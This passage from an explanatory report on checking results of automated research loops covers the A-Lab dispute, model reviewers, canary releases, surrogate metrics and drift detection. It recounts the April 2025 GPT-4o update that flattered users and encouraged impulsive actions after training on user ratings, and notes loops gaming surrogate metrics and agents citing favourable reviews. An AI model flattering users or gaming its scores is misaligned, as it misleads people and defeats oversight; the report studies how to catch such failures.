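| The proposed structure fits the X-ray pattern very poorly | 18 |
| The analysis used a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| Nothing shows that the atoms are ordered as predicted, and a disordered version is already known | 24 |
| The compound was already in the standard reference database | 3 |

The most common error involves disordered compounds, in which two elements share the same crystal positions more or less at random instead of each having its own. The database that supplied A-Lab's targets contains no disordered compounds, so when the laboratory made a known one, the software could misidentify it as a new ordered compound. Five of the "new" compounds were probably variants of Naples Yellow, a pigment that the ancient Egyptians used.

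The prediction and the analysis thus shared a blind spot. Leeman and colleagues argue that researchers who claim a new material must also show that no mixture of known materials explains the data equally well. A-Lab's software mainly looked for evidence of its target.

Gerbrand Ceder, one of A-Lab's leaders, replied in December 2023 with more data that he said confirmed the results. According to Chemistry World (2024), he had "no doubt that a human can perform a higher-quality refinement", but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

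Nature corrected the paper in January 2026, according to *Jiritsuteki kagaku hakken no jidai* (2026), a Japanese book on automated science. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues write that by "new" they had meant new to the platform and not necessarily to science. They also removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake and re-analysed the other 40 successes by hand. They confirmed 36 and found four inconclusive, so the success rate fell from 71% to 63%. Other scientists reviewed the re-analysis.

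The specialists therefore overturned the claim of discovery, but A-Lab's team still maintains that the laboratory made most of its targets. X-ray data may not settle the rest of the dispute. Tin and antimony, for example, scatter X-rays so similarly that the ordered and disordered versions of a compound containing both can produce almost the same pattern. The underlying problem continues. *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions* (Juelsholt, 2025) describes a compound that Microsoft's MatterGen predicted as new but that turned out to be disordered when chemists made it.

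### Evidence missing from the package

A reviewer who sees only the finished work may be unable to tell what it leaves out. Waks and Glocker (2026), in *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify*, tested this using only language models as reviewers. They wrote eight small study packages and made a copy of each with one fault added. Eighteen models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed all 16 packages separately, without seeing the approved study plans.

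Six of the faults contradicted something else in the package, such as a claim about outside use supported only by internal data. Between 16 and 18 of the models caught each one. The other two faults were omissions. Only two models noticed that a package did not explain how the data had been split, and only one noticed a missing results file.

The models did not declare any of the faulty packages sound. In 33 of the 36 reviews of packages with omissions, they gave no verdict, mostly because they abstained. Their instructions listed both omissions as defects, but also told them to abstain if they lacked information and not to treat absence of evidence as evidence of a defect. Different instructions might have produced a different result. Treating each missing verdict as a request for more documents would have exposed nearly all the omissions, but the models also gave no verdict in 48% of reviews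 of sound packages.

Better reviewers can't completely solve this problem. Suppose one study plan requires a test at a second hospital and another does not. A package without that test looks the same under either plan, but it is incomplete under the first. If a plan called for 24 runs and the package reports only the 20 that succeeded, the results may look consistent, and the reviewer needs the original plan to see that four are missing.

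### How much one review proves

NeurIPS measured its reviewers' reliability in 2014 and 2021 by sending the same papers to two separate committees. Kirgis and colleagues summarise the results: the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. These figures fit an acceptance rate of about 25%. Two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would disagree on 37.5% of them, so the real committees disagreed only about a third less often than chance would predict.

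An owner can correct for this noise when estimating how many promoted candidates are sound. Let *s* be the probability that a reviewer accepts a sound candidate and *f* the probability that the reviewer accepts an unsound one. If *t* is the share of candidates that are sound, the acceptance rate is *a* = *ts* + (1 − *t*)*f*, and therefore

*t* = (*a* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

METR's adjustment uses *s* = 0.68 and assumes that *f* is zero. With an acceptance rate of 39% for AI patches that passed the tests, a little under 60% of them would be sound. If maintainers accept 10% of unsound patches, the estimate falls to about 50%.

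The estimate of *s* comes from only 47 human patches, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 55% to 81%. METR's published intervals do not include this uncertainty. Across that range, the average gap between test scores and adjusted merge rates would vary from about 16 to 30 points. The gap is almost certainly real, but METR's standard error of 2.7 points understates the uncertainty in its size.

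Noise matters even more when an owner has to decide about a single candidate. The next table assumes *s* = 0.68 and *f* = 0.10, with reviewers whose errors are independent:

| Verdict | Chance the candidate is sound, if half of all candidates are | Chance if a fifth are |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer accepts | 87% | 63% |
| One reviewer rejects | 26% | 8% |
| Two reviewers accept | 98% | 92% |
| Two reviewers disagree | 71% | 38% |
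| Two reviewers reject | 11% | 3% |

When half the candidates are sound, an acceptance from these strict reviewers is stronger evidence than a rejection. An owner who discards every candidate that one reviewer rejects will lose 32% of the sound ones. A second review helps considerably, but less than the table suggests if both reviewers tend to make the same mistakes.

### Can models replace the reviewers?

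Model reviewers cost far less than experts. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues could consult a reviewer model and three outside review tools that cost up to $60 per review. The reviewer model never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision, and it raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers, such as the arbitrary choice of traits.

This is weaker support for model reviewers than it seems, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. The model reviews mostly recommended a weak rejection, which is milder than the human verdicts, and they mixed fatal objections with minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats. One of the outside tools recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that verdict in their final reports.

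Adding more models doesn't help much if they make the same mistakes. When the errors of *n* reviewers have an average correlation of ρ, their average verdict is about as precise as that of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent reviewers. In Waks and Glocker's experiment, nearly all the models missed the same two faults, and the correlation across the faulty packages was about 0.7. By this formula, the average verdict of the 18 models was about as precise as that of 1.4 independent reviewers. Much of that correlation probably comes from the missing study plans and the shared instructions, so people given the same packages might have done no better.

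A reviewer is more likely to share the research agent's blind spots when both are the same model, as they were in Anthropic's study of alignment failures. Human reviewers can share blind spots too. A-Lab's paper passed peer review at Nature before specialists in crystal structure noticed the problem with disorder. Choosing experts whose training differs from that of the people who built the loop probably helps more than adding experts with similar training.

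A model reviewer also becomes part of the fast validator if the loop can revise the work in response to the reviewer's comments. Models are still useful for checking every promoted candidate for contradictions, as long as people also review a random sample that includes candidates the models approved.

### A review procedure

The following procedure takes these problems into account.

1. Draw the sample at random from the promoted candidates, and include a few that the loop discarded. Mix in some good human work and some work with deliberate faults. The reviewers' verdicts on these controls provide estimates of *s* and *f*. The discarded candidates can show whether the fast validator rejects good work. In METR's study, maintainers looked at failing patches for 27 issues and found a valid one for only one issue, although METR had not chosen those patches at random.

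2. Hide the fast score and the identity of whoever produced the work. METR did not tell the maintainers who had written each patch, but did tell them that the patches had passed automatic tests, because they could not run the tests themselves. This may have made them less likely to look for bugs, in which case the true gap is larger. METR also put competing patches for the same issue in separate rounds, and found no sign that the maintainers became stricter or more lenient over time.

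3. Give reviewers the code, raw data, logs and original plan. Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct A-Lab's measurements from published graphs, which made their own analysis less precise. Logs usually contain the fast score, so someone should remove it or withhold the logs until the reviewer has recorded a first verdict.

4. Write the rubric before the first review, with separate questions about whether the conclusion follows, whether the comparison is fair, whether the work is usable and whether it is new. A-Lab's success rate combined two questions, whether the laboratory had made the target and whether the target was new. Reviewers should also rate how close the work is to acceptable. METR's maintainers rejected 32% of the human patches, but on average rated the human patches as 90% of the way to being mergeable. A yes-or-no verdict would have concealed how minor many of their objections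 were.

5. Assign two reviewers, who record their verdicts before they talk to each other. If that costs too much, a second review of part of the sample still gives an estimate of how often reviewers disagree. The section on detecting drift covers how many reviews an owner needs.

6. Ask a third expert to settle disagreements by examining the disputed evidence and, where possible, rerunning the experiment. A simple majority vote helps less. If each reviewer accepts 68% of sound candidates and their errors are independent, a majority of three accepts only 76%. The owner should keep the original verdicts, because the final decisions alone don't show how often the reviewers disagreed.

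## Limited deployment as a test

In a limited deployment, the owner releases a promoted candidate to a small share of real users, customers or machines and studies the results before deciding whether to release it to the rest. The small live trades in the section on walk-forward tests are one example. Real use can expose faults that the test data didn't reveal and the reviewers didn't anticipate, but only if the faults appear during the trial and affect something the owner measures.

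### How a canary release works

Software companies have turned limited deployment into a routine, the canary release, which takes its name from the birds that miners carried to detect poisonous gas. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter in its handbook on keeping services reliable, sets out the method. Kaul and Phillips, in *Introducing Kayenta*, describe a tool that Google and Netflix built to automate it. A release goes through six steps:

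1. Developers run the ordinary tests, which should already give them reasonable confidence in the new version.
2. The system sends a small share of real traffic, such as 1%, to the new version, the canary.
3. A control group runs the old version at the same time. Kayenta starts fresh copies of the old version for this, because a server that has just started behaves differently from one that has run for weeks. Comparing the canary with earlier results is riskier, since Monday's users may behave differently from Sunday's.
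4. The system compares a few metrics that the owner has chosen in advance. Google recommends no more than about a dozen, starting with those that users notice, such as failed requests and slow responses.
5. A fixed rule turns the comparison into a score from 0 to 100. Depending on the score, the release continues, waits for a human decision or rolls back automatically.
6. If the canary passes, the owner repeats the comparison with a larger share of traffic and subtler metrics.

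Sending the new version only a small share of the traffic limits the damage. If it fails 20% of its requests and receives 5% of the traffic, the overall failure rate rises by only one percentage point. The owner has to measure the two versions separately, because such a small rise is easy to miss in the total.

Spinnaker's *How canary judgment works* describes the default rule for judging a canary, which came from Netflix. For each metric, the rule estimates the difference between the canary and the control, with a 98% confidence interval. It flags the metric only if both the whole interval is further from zero than a quarter of the estimated difference and the change exceeds a limit set by the owner. The canary's score is a weighted percentage of the metrics that pass. If the owner marks a metric as critical, a large enough deterioration in that metric sets the whole score to zero.

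If the errors are roughly normal, the first condition requires a difference of about 3.1 standard errors. False alarms are therefore rare, but noisy data can hide a real problem. In one of Spinnaker's examples, response times rise by 23%, above the 20% limit, but the canary still passes because the measurements vary too much. An owner who needs more assurance can instead pass a candidate only if the interval excludes any deterioration larger than the limit.

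Missing data can also help a bad candidate pass. By default, the rule ignores a metric without data, although the canary fails if at least half the metrics are missing. A candidate that breaks its own error log could therefore pass unless the owner has marked the error metric as required.

Published evidence on how much canaries help comes mainly from the companies that use them. Waze, which makes a navigation app, estimates that canaries can prevent a quarter of the incidents on its services, according to Google Cloud. *The Data Canary* (Amados, 2026) describes a newer system at Netflix that uses real traffic to test changes to the data about its films and series. The system detects faults in under ten minutes and blocks the change.

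### Shadow running, A/B tests and holdbacks

Three other methods also use real traffic, but they answer different questions:

| Method | Who receives the candidate's output | Typical length | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Nobody: the candidate processes copies of real requests, and the system discards its answers | Hours to days | Does it work on real inputs? |
| Canary release | A small share of users | Minutes to days | Is it clearly worse than the old version? |
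| A/B test | A random group of users | Days to three months | Which version has better results on average? |
| Long-term holdback | Everyone except a small random group, which keeps the old version | Months to years | Do the benefits last? |

Shadow running protects users but can't show how they would react. Its results can also be misleading when the two versions share resources. For example, if the old version has just loaded the same data into a shared cache, the candidate will seem faster than it is. A holdback measures lasting effects, including users' reactions, but it denies some users an improvement and requires engineers to maintain an old version.

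### How much traffic a canary needs

Suppose that 0.5% of requests normally fail, and the owner wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 1%. With failure rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

requests, which is roughly 4,700. The number grows quickly when the failures are rarer or the change is smaller:

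| Failure rate in the control | Failure rate in the canary | Requests in each group | Time at one request per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 20% | About 35 | Under a minute |
| 0.5% | 1% | 4,700 | 1.3 hours |
| 0.5% | 0.55% | 328,000 | 3.8 days |
| 0.005% | 0.01% | 471,000 | 5.5 days |

These figures assume that requests fail independently. If each user sends 20 requests that all succeed or all fail, the test needs 20 times as many requests. A system that repeats the comparison every few minutes has many chances to raise a false alarm, so it needs a stricter threshold and more traffic.

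Google strongly advises running only one canary at a time, because overlapping canaries can affect each other's results. If each takes a day, a team can test seven candidates a week, but the hypothetical team from the first section promotes 20. Faster checks therefore have to come first to reduce that number, and also because every bad candidate that reaches this stage harms real users. Sometimes a candidate brings no benefit in production, as in Anthropic's April 2026 study (see the section on how slow checks are gamed).

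Some research loops already use canaries. Neo4j's *The Autonomous Performance Agent* (2026), the summary of a conference talk due in November, describes an agent at Netflix that looks for wasted computing power in live services, proposes code changes and tests them with canaries. The summary gives no results, but it says that production measurements inform every decision. If those measurements also guide what the agent tries next, the owner needs a separate slow check, such as a holdback.

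### Harms that a short canary misses

A short canary can miss a serious harm that few people experience. If a fault harms one user in 10,000, a canary with 5,000 users has a 39% chance of including at least one case, and one case would be hard to distinguish from ordinary complaints.

Other harms take time to develop. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, report on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. They list several changes whose early and late effects had opposite signs:

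| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality signals from one group's ranking | Activity was higher by most measures after a month | Activity was lower after two years |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent on the site fell at first | Time spent was higher after a year |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time was higher than in the holdback group after three months |

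Anyone deciding from the early results would have wrongly approved the first change and wrongly rejected the other two.

The workshop's participants mostly agreed that such reversals are rare, and that the published literature exaggerates how common they are because they make interesting stories. They named low-quality content, pricing, and aggressive charging in games as the areas of greatest risk. However, nobody has a reliable count of reversals, because platforms run few long experiments and usually stop the obviously bad ones early.

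Effects that change only in size are more common. On social media, the effect of a ranking change on the number of daily users can take about a month to reach half its final size. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, only 15% of it is present after a week. Detecting an effect that small takes about 45 times as many users as detecting the full effect. A short trial also gives too much weight to frequent users, because it leaves out people who don't visit while it runs.

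### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review.

The offline evaluations, which measure a model's answers before any users see them, generally looked good, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said the update's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style.

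OpenAI had to choose between the good test results and the testers' impressions, and it released the update because users had responded well. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week at the time, so even a few days of bad behaviour could affect many people. Restoring the old model couldn't undo any decisions that people had made on the updated model's advice.

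The A/B test was weak evidence because it used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added a training reward based on the same ratings. People often approve of answers that agree with them, so the ratings were poor at detecting sycophancy in both training and testing. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

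The testers had noticed something the numbers did not show, but their doubts did not stop the release. A slow check protects users only if a bad result can block a candidate. OpenAI has since promised to block releases over problems such as deception, hallucination and personality, even when A/B results look good and the evidence is only qualitative. It also added tests for sycophancy to its release process and said it may let volunteers try some updates before release.

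OpenAI's account omits how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. If such doubts are common, giving every tester a veto would block many good updates. A warning could instead pause the release until someone has tested the concern. Either way, the owner should decide before the trial which results will stop the release and who may overrule them, because people are tempted to dismiss a warning when the numbers are good.

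### Predicting long-run results from short tests

Companies often can't wait for long-run results, so they use a surrogate, an early measurement that stands in for a later one. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, examined how well this works in Netflix tests that compared 1,098 versions of its personalisation algorithms with control groups. For each test, a model predicted each user's daily average over 63 days from their first 14 days of data. The researchers then compared each version's predicted effect with the effect Netflix measured after 63 days.

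They assumed that Netflix would launch a version if its effect was positive and statistically significant:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Agreement between the 14-day and 63-day decisions | About 95% |
| Share of 14-day launches that the 63-day results supported (precision) | 79% |
| Share of 63-day launches that the 14-day results found (recall) | 65% |
| Launches at 14 days of versions that were significantly harmful at 63 | None |

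The 95% figure is less impressive than it sounds because most versions made no clear difference. The precision and recall figures imply that only about 10% of versions should have been launched, so a rule that never launched anything would have agreed with the 63-day decisions about 90% of the time. The absence of harmful launches is more reassuring, although 63 days is too short to reveal a reversal like Facebook's.

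Zhang and colleagues argue that the shorter tests are still worth using. With 65% recall, Netflix would need about 53% more tests to find the same gains, but two-week tests would let it run several times as many. This assumes that Netflix has enough good ideas to test and that extra tests require few resources.

The comparison also favours the surrogate, because the first 14 days are part of the 63-day average. A group that does well by chance in those two weeks will look good on both measures. To avoid this, Sigerson and colleagues describe splitting the users in each group at random, then measuring the short-run effect in one half and the long-run effect in the other. Both halves reflect the same real effect, but chance variation in one does not carry over to the other.

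Surrogates are also less reliable for new kinds of change. One workshop participant gave the example of a platform where engagement after seven days predicts engagement after 60. If a team starts sending a notification every seventh day, it can raise seven-day engagement without affecting 60-day engagement. A research loop that optimises a surrogate is likely to find tricks like this.

More recent work tests surrogates against past decisions. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) compares possible launch rules on 123 past Netflix tests. The analysis led Netflix to adopt a new short-term metric, which the company has since computed for 257 tests. *PROXIMA* (2026) presents a method for scoring an existing surrogate and finding the groups of users for whom it fails. Sigerson and colleagues still conclude that there is "no substitute" for well-run long-term experiments,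 and that even a few of them can show whether a surrogate works.

### Simulated and real robots

Robotics has a similar problem, because real trials are slow and need people to supervise them. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a set of simulated environments called SIMPLER and compared it with real robots in about 1,500 trials. The candidates were policies, which are programs that choose a robot's movements from its camera images.

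A simulator can be useful even if its success rates are wrong, as long as it ranks the policies correctly. Li and colleagues therefore introduced the mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV, which measures how serious the ranking errors are. For each policy, one finds every other policy that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it and takes the largest difference in real success rate. The MMRV is the average of these values over all *N* policies:

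MMRV = (1/*N*) × Σᵢ maxⱼ |*R*ᵢ − *R*ⱼ| × *v*ᵢⱼ.

*R* is the real success rate, and *v*ᵢⱼ is 1 if the simulator ranks policies *i* and *j* in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. Suppose three policies succeed in 80%, 70% and 20% of real trials. If the simulator swaps the first two, the MMRV is (0.1 + 0.1 + 0)/3 = 0.07. If it swaps the last two, the MMRV is (0 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3 = 0.33. An ordinary rank correlation is 0.5 in both cases, although the second mistake is much worse.

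Li and colleagues compared three fast validators on six policies and three kinds of task:

| Fast validator | Average MMRV (lower is better) | Average correlation with real success |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting the movements in recorded demonstrations | 0.375 | 0.31 |
| Simulator with many randomly varied appearances | 0.143 | 0.78 |
| Simulator that closely matches the real scene's appearance | 0.056 | 0.92 |

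The best simulator ranked the policies far better than the prediction error did. But six policies are a small sample, and some were early versions of one policy, which had received little training and should be easy to rank. Real trials are also noisy. With 25 trials per policy, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of 10 percentage points, so a small MMRV can come from chance alone.

The simulator's accuracy also depended on seemingly trivial details, such as the colour of the robot arm. One policy, Octo-Base, never succeeded with the simulated arm's original colours, but succeeded 29.3% of the time with one set of corrected colours. To test whether this sensitivity also occurred on the real robot, the researchers covered its arm in gift wrap. Octo-Base was more sensitive to the change than another policy, as the simulator had predicted.

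*Offline validation* (2026), a robotics project's notes on recent papers, summarises a study that compared the prediction error of 27 policies with their success on 49 simulated tasks and four real ones. Lower error generally went with more success, with a rank correlation of −0.61. But among versions trained on different amounts of data, the correlation was +0.90, so versions with higher error usually succeeded more often. Scoring only the critical moments, such as the grasp, and allowing for small differences in timing strengthened the overall correlation to −0.87. Because only four of the tasks were real, the results are weaker evidence about real robots.

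The other study, AutoEval, found that a newer policy called Open-π0 almost always failed in SIMPLER on a task that it could do in reality. A simulator that ranks one family of policies well can therefore underrate a good policy from another, so an owner who changes the kind of policy needs new real trials to check the simulator. AutoEval runs such trials by having robots reset the scene themselves and a model judge whether they succeeded, which took about 99% less human time than human-run evaluations. Its results had a correlation of 0.94 with those of the human-run evaluations.

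## How many slow checks are needed to detect drift

The hypothetical team from the first section runs one slow check a week, so after ten weeks it has checked ten of its 200 promoted candidates. Ten checks are almost certainly enough to detect a loop in which a third of the promotions are worthless, but they give only a rough estimate of the average gap and can easily miss a gap that has just begun to grow.

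### Finding at least one false promotion

Call a promotion false if the candidate is not a real improvement. If a fraction *p* of promotions are false and the slow check recognises every false one, *m* randomly chosen checks will find at least one with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*.

If 30% of promotions are false, nine checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one. For a 95% chance, 59 checks are needed if 5% are false, and 299 if 1% are false. Medical researchers use the same calculation. *Angiopoietin-like 3-derivative LNA043 for cartilage regeneration in osteoarthritis*, a report on an early drug trial, notes that three patients give at least a 70% chance of seeing a side effect that occurs in 34% of patients. A rare side effect would probably not appear in a group that small.

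The formula slightly overstates the number of checks needed when they cover much of a small group. If six of one week's 20 promotions are false, seven checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one of them.

If *m* checks find no false promotions, the **rule of three** puts the true rate of false promotions below about 3/*m*, with 95% confidence. The rule works well above 30 checks and gives a slightly high limit below that. For ten clean checks it gives 30%, while the exact limit is 26%, so the team could have 50 false promotions among its 200 and still find none in ten checks. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide for drug-safety staff, points out that the rule also applies to subgroups. If only three of the ten checked candidates changed the training data, the exact limit for promotions of that kind is 63%.

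When a study reports no harms, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If a slow check recognises only half of the false promotions, detecting drift takes about twice as many checks, because *p* in the formula becomes *p*/2. If both the fast validator and the slow check miss a type of flaw entirely, clean results put no limit on how common that flaw could be.

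Slow checks also reject good candidates. METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. If reviewers were that strict, they would reject at least one of nine sound candidates 97% of the time. A single rejection is therefore very weak evidence of drift, which is another reason to include known good work in the sample.

### Measuring the average gap

An average gap based on *m* random checks has a standard error of *s*/√*m*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the individual gaps. In the earlier example, real quality and the fast validator's error both had a standard deviation of 1 point, and the 20 weekly winners had an average gap of 1.7 points from luck alone. If the slow check's error also has a standard deviation of 1 point, the gaps of promoted candidates have a standard deviation of about 1.25 points. Ten checks then measure their average gap to within about 0.8 points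 with 95% confidence. Measuring it to within 0.5 points takes 24 checks, and measuring it to within 0.25 points takes 96.

These figures assume that the team runs both tests on the same candidates. If it compared the average fast score of one group with the average slow-check result of another, differences in real quality between the groups would add noise. For two random groups of *m* candidates, the variance of the estimated gap is

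(σ² + σₛ² + 2τ²)/*m*,

where σₛ is the standard deviation of the slow check's error, and σ and τ are those of the fast validator's error and of real quality, as before. With the same candidates in both tests, quality cancels out and the 2τ² disappears. When all three standard deviations are 1, this halves the number of checks. If τ is 3, it cuts the number by 90%. The saving among promoted candidates is only about an eighth, because their fast scores are already much alike.

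The team can also use the average gap to correct the scores of candidates that nobody checked. The candidates it promotes lead the average candidate by about 3.4 points on the fast score, so subtracting the average gap of 1.7 ± 0.8 points leaves a real lead of 0.9 to 2.5 points. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) develops the same idea for grading text, combining language models' grades for every item with human grades for a small share.

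### Noticing a change

A ten-week average hides a problem that began in the ninth week. To notice a change quickly, the owner needs a rule that gives old results less weight once they are no longer relevant.

The rule should also exclude the initial gap. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) recommends reporting the gap's growth separately from its starting value, since a validator can start out badly calibrated without getting worse. For the team, the starting value is the 1.7 points due to luck.

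The CUSUM rule (short for cumulative sum), which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, keeps a running total of the excess. After each check, the owner calculates how far the new gap lies above the baseline in standard deviations,

*z* = (gap − baseline)/*s*,

and updates the total:

*C* = max(0, previous *C* + *z* − *k*).

An alarm sounds when *C* exceeds a threshold *h*. The allowance *k* stops ordinary variation from accumulating in *C*, and is usually set to half the rise the team wants to detect. Suppose *k* is 0.5 and the team's first three gaps are 3.2, 1.2 and 4.2 points. The values of *z* are 1.2, −0.4 and 2.0, so *C* goes from 0.7 to 0 and then to 1.5. Because *C* can't fall below zero, a long run of good results doesn't delay a later alarm.

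*Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, from an online textbook on quality control, shows why adding up small excesses helps. In its example, the average of a series rises by 1.3 standard deviations after the seventh observation. None of the next eight observations is more than three standard deviations from the old average, so a rule that tests each one separately against that limit never raises an alarm. CUSUM with *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5 raises one at the twelfth observation, five after the change.

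Any such rule has a false-alarm interval, the average number of checks between alarms when nothing has changed, and a detection delay, the average number of checks from a change to its alarm. Raising *h* lengthens both. The delays for *h* = 5 below come from the textbook. The textbook's false-alarm interval of 465 checks is for a chart that monitors both rises and falls, and monitoring only rises roughly doubles it. The column for *h* = 3 uses a standard approximation.

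| Change in the average gap | Checks until an alarm, *h* = 5 | Checks until an alarm, *h* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | About 930 | About 120 |
| Rise of 0.5 standard deviations | 38 | 17 |
| Rise of 1 standard deviation | 10.4 | 6.4 |
| Rise of 2 standard deviations | 4.0 | 2.7 |

At one check a week, *h* = 5 means a false alarm every 18 years, which is stricter than the team needs. With *h* = 3, the team would investigate a false alarm about every two years and notice real changes sooner.

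The loop keeps scoring candidates during the delay, and the number it scores before the alarm is the delay in checks divided by the audit rate. The team checks 0.1% of its candidates, so a delay of 6.4 checks means 6,400 candidates, 128 of them promoted. If each slow check takes two weeks to return a result, the loop scores another 2,000 candidates while waiting. Doubling the audit rate halves the 6,400 candidates but doesn't change the 2,000 scored during the two-week wait.

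These figures depend on an accurate baseline. If the team estimates the baseline from its first ten checks, the standard error is about 0.4 points. A baseline too low by that amount would cut the false-alarm interval for *h* = 5 from about 930 checks to about 90. The baseline also moves if the team changes its promotion rule, because candidates that pass a stricter rule tend to owe more of their scores to luck.

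A simpler rule can be good enough when checks are easy to run and false alarms do little harm. In *Beneath the Diff*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran loops modelled on autoresearch for 300 experiments on each of four language-model tasks. After every tenth experiment, a hidden program tested the current best version on other benchmarks of the same ability. When the task was fine-tuning a model to follow instructions, the gap more than tripled between experiments 60 and 300. Its size is unclear, because the paper reports a final gap of 0.171 but the published gains imply 0.048. In the version with an alarm, the loop went back to an earlier program whenever the gap exceeded the 80th percentile of the gaps in the first 30 experiments.

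A limit at the 80th percentile can cause a false alarm in up to one check in five, and each run had only three readings to set it. Still, the full system went back just 2.7 times per run on average, and each check took 35 seconds, while an experiment took five minutes. Checking every 5, 10 or 20 experiments made no clear difference on the fine-tuning task, where 77% to 81% of the gains carried over to the hidden benchmarks. A team needs a stricter rule if each check costs $2,000 and each alarm leads to days of work.

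### Looking at the results after every check

If an owner runs an ordinary significance test after each check instead of using CUSUM, and stops the loop as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05, the false-alarm rate will exceed 5%. The 5% rate applies to a single test on a sample whose size the owner fixed in advance, and each further test adds another chance of a false alarm. With normal data and no real change, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19% after ten tests and 32% after 50, and it approaches certainty if the testing continues.

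Johari and Pekelis (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, describe this problem in online experiments, where people watch the results on a dashboard and stop when they like what they see. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulates the same problem in surveys where the true effect is zero. Testing after every ten respondents, from 100 to 2,500, severely inflated the ordinary test's false-positive rate. The rate stayed below 5% with a test designed for continuous monitoring.

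One way to build such a test is to imagine a gambler who bets that the gap has risen. The gambler starts with $1, and after each check the owner multiplies the stake by e^(*z* − 1/2). If the gap is still at its baseline and *z* has a standard normal distribution, this factor averages exactly 1, so the gambler can't expect to profit. The owner can then look after every check and sound the alarm if the stake reaches $20. By Ville's inequality, the chance of a false alarm over the life of the loop is at most 1 in 20, or 5%. If the gap has been one standard deviation too high from the start, the stake takes about seven checks to reach $20.

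The logarithm of the factor is *z* − 1/2, which is what CUSUM adds at each step when *k* is 0.5. CUSUM is therefore the same bet, except that the gambler gets a new $1 whenever the stake falls below $1. The new money helps when the change comes late. After 20 checks without a change, a gambler without new money has typically lost almost everything, and would need about 27 more checks to reach $20 after a rise of one standard deviation. But CUSUM will eventually give a false alarm, and it limits only how often this happens. The single bet limits the chance of ever having a false alarm, which *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) notes often means a longer delay.

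These calculations assume normal errors, but a scoring fault can produce gaps that are far from normal. *E-detectors* (2022) extends the betting method to other data, such as scores between fixed limits, and guarantees a minimum false-alarm interval even if the results are not independent. The overview *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes these as the first methods with such a guarantee for many kinds of data whose distribution is unknown.

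The same mathematics produces a confidence interval that stays valid however often the owner looks. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes a commercial version at Adobe. The team could also use the interval to end a special audit early, once the whole interval lies below the largest gap it can accept. *RiLACS* (2021) applies the same idea to elections, where officials draw ballots at random and certify the result once the whole interval supports the declared winner. Such intervals are wider than ordinary ones. After ten checks, one tuned for that sample size would extend about 1.2 points on each side of the team's average gap, compared with 0.8 for an ordinary interval.

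*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) combines these ideas in a system that releases some changes to a language-model product based on offline tests. The system runs a full experiment on a random share of those releases, and a change detector reverts to the old policy if the outcomes no longer match the predictions. In simulations with a 5% limit on false alarms, 2.5% of runs had a false alarm. The 5% limit is only a rule of thumb because the simulated system kept re-estimating its prediction model, which the theory doesn't allow for.

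### Choosing which candidates to check

Owners are tempted to spend scarce checks on the candidates that look most suspicious. This finds some faults faster, but it distorts the average gap:

| Candidates checked | What the checks find quickly | Effect on the average gap | What they miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ones from the whole search | Good work that the loop rejected | None | Most false promotions, since only one of the team's candidates in 50 is promoted |
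| Winners only | Faults in the candidates that the loop uses | Luck raises it, to 1.7 points in the example, where the average over all candidates is zero | Good work that the loop rejected |
| Large jumps in the fast score | Exploited flaws | Raises it further, because a large jump usually contains more luck | Gradual drift |
| Candidates with uncertain scores | Noise, and disagreements between fast tests | Can raise or lower it | Flaws that every fast test shares |

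The owner can remove these distortions by choosing at random but with unequal probabilities, and then weighting each result. If candidate *i* had a probability π*ᵢ* of receiving a check, its gap counts 1/π*ᵢ* times:

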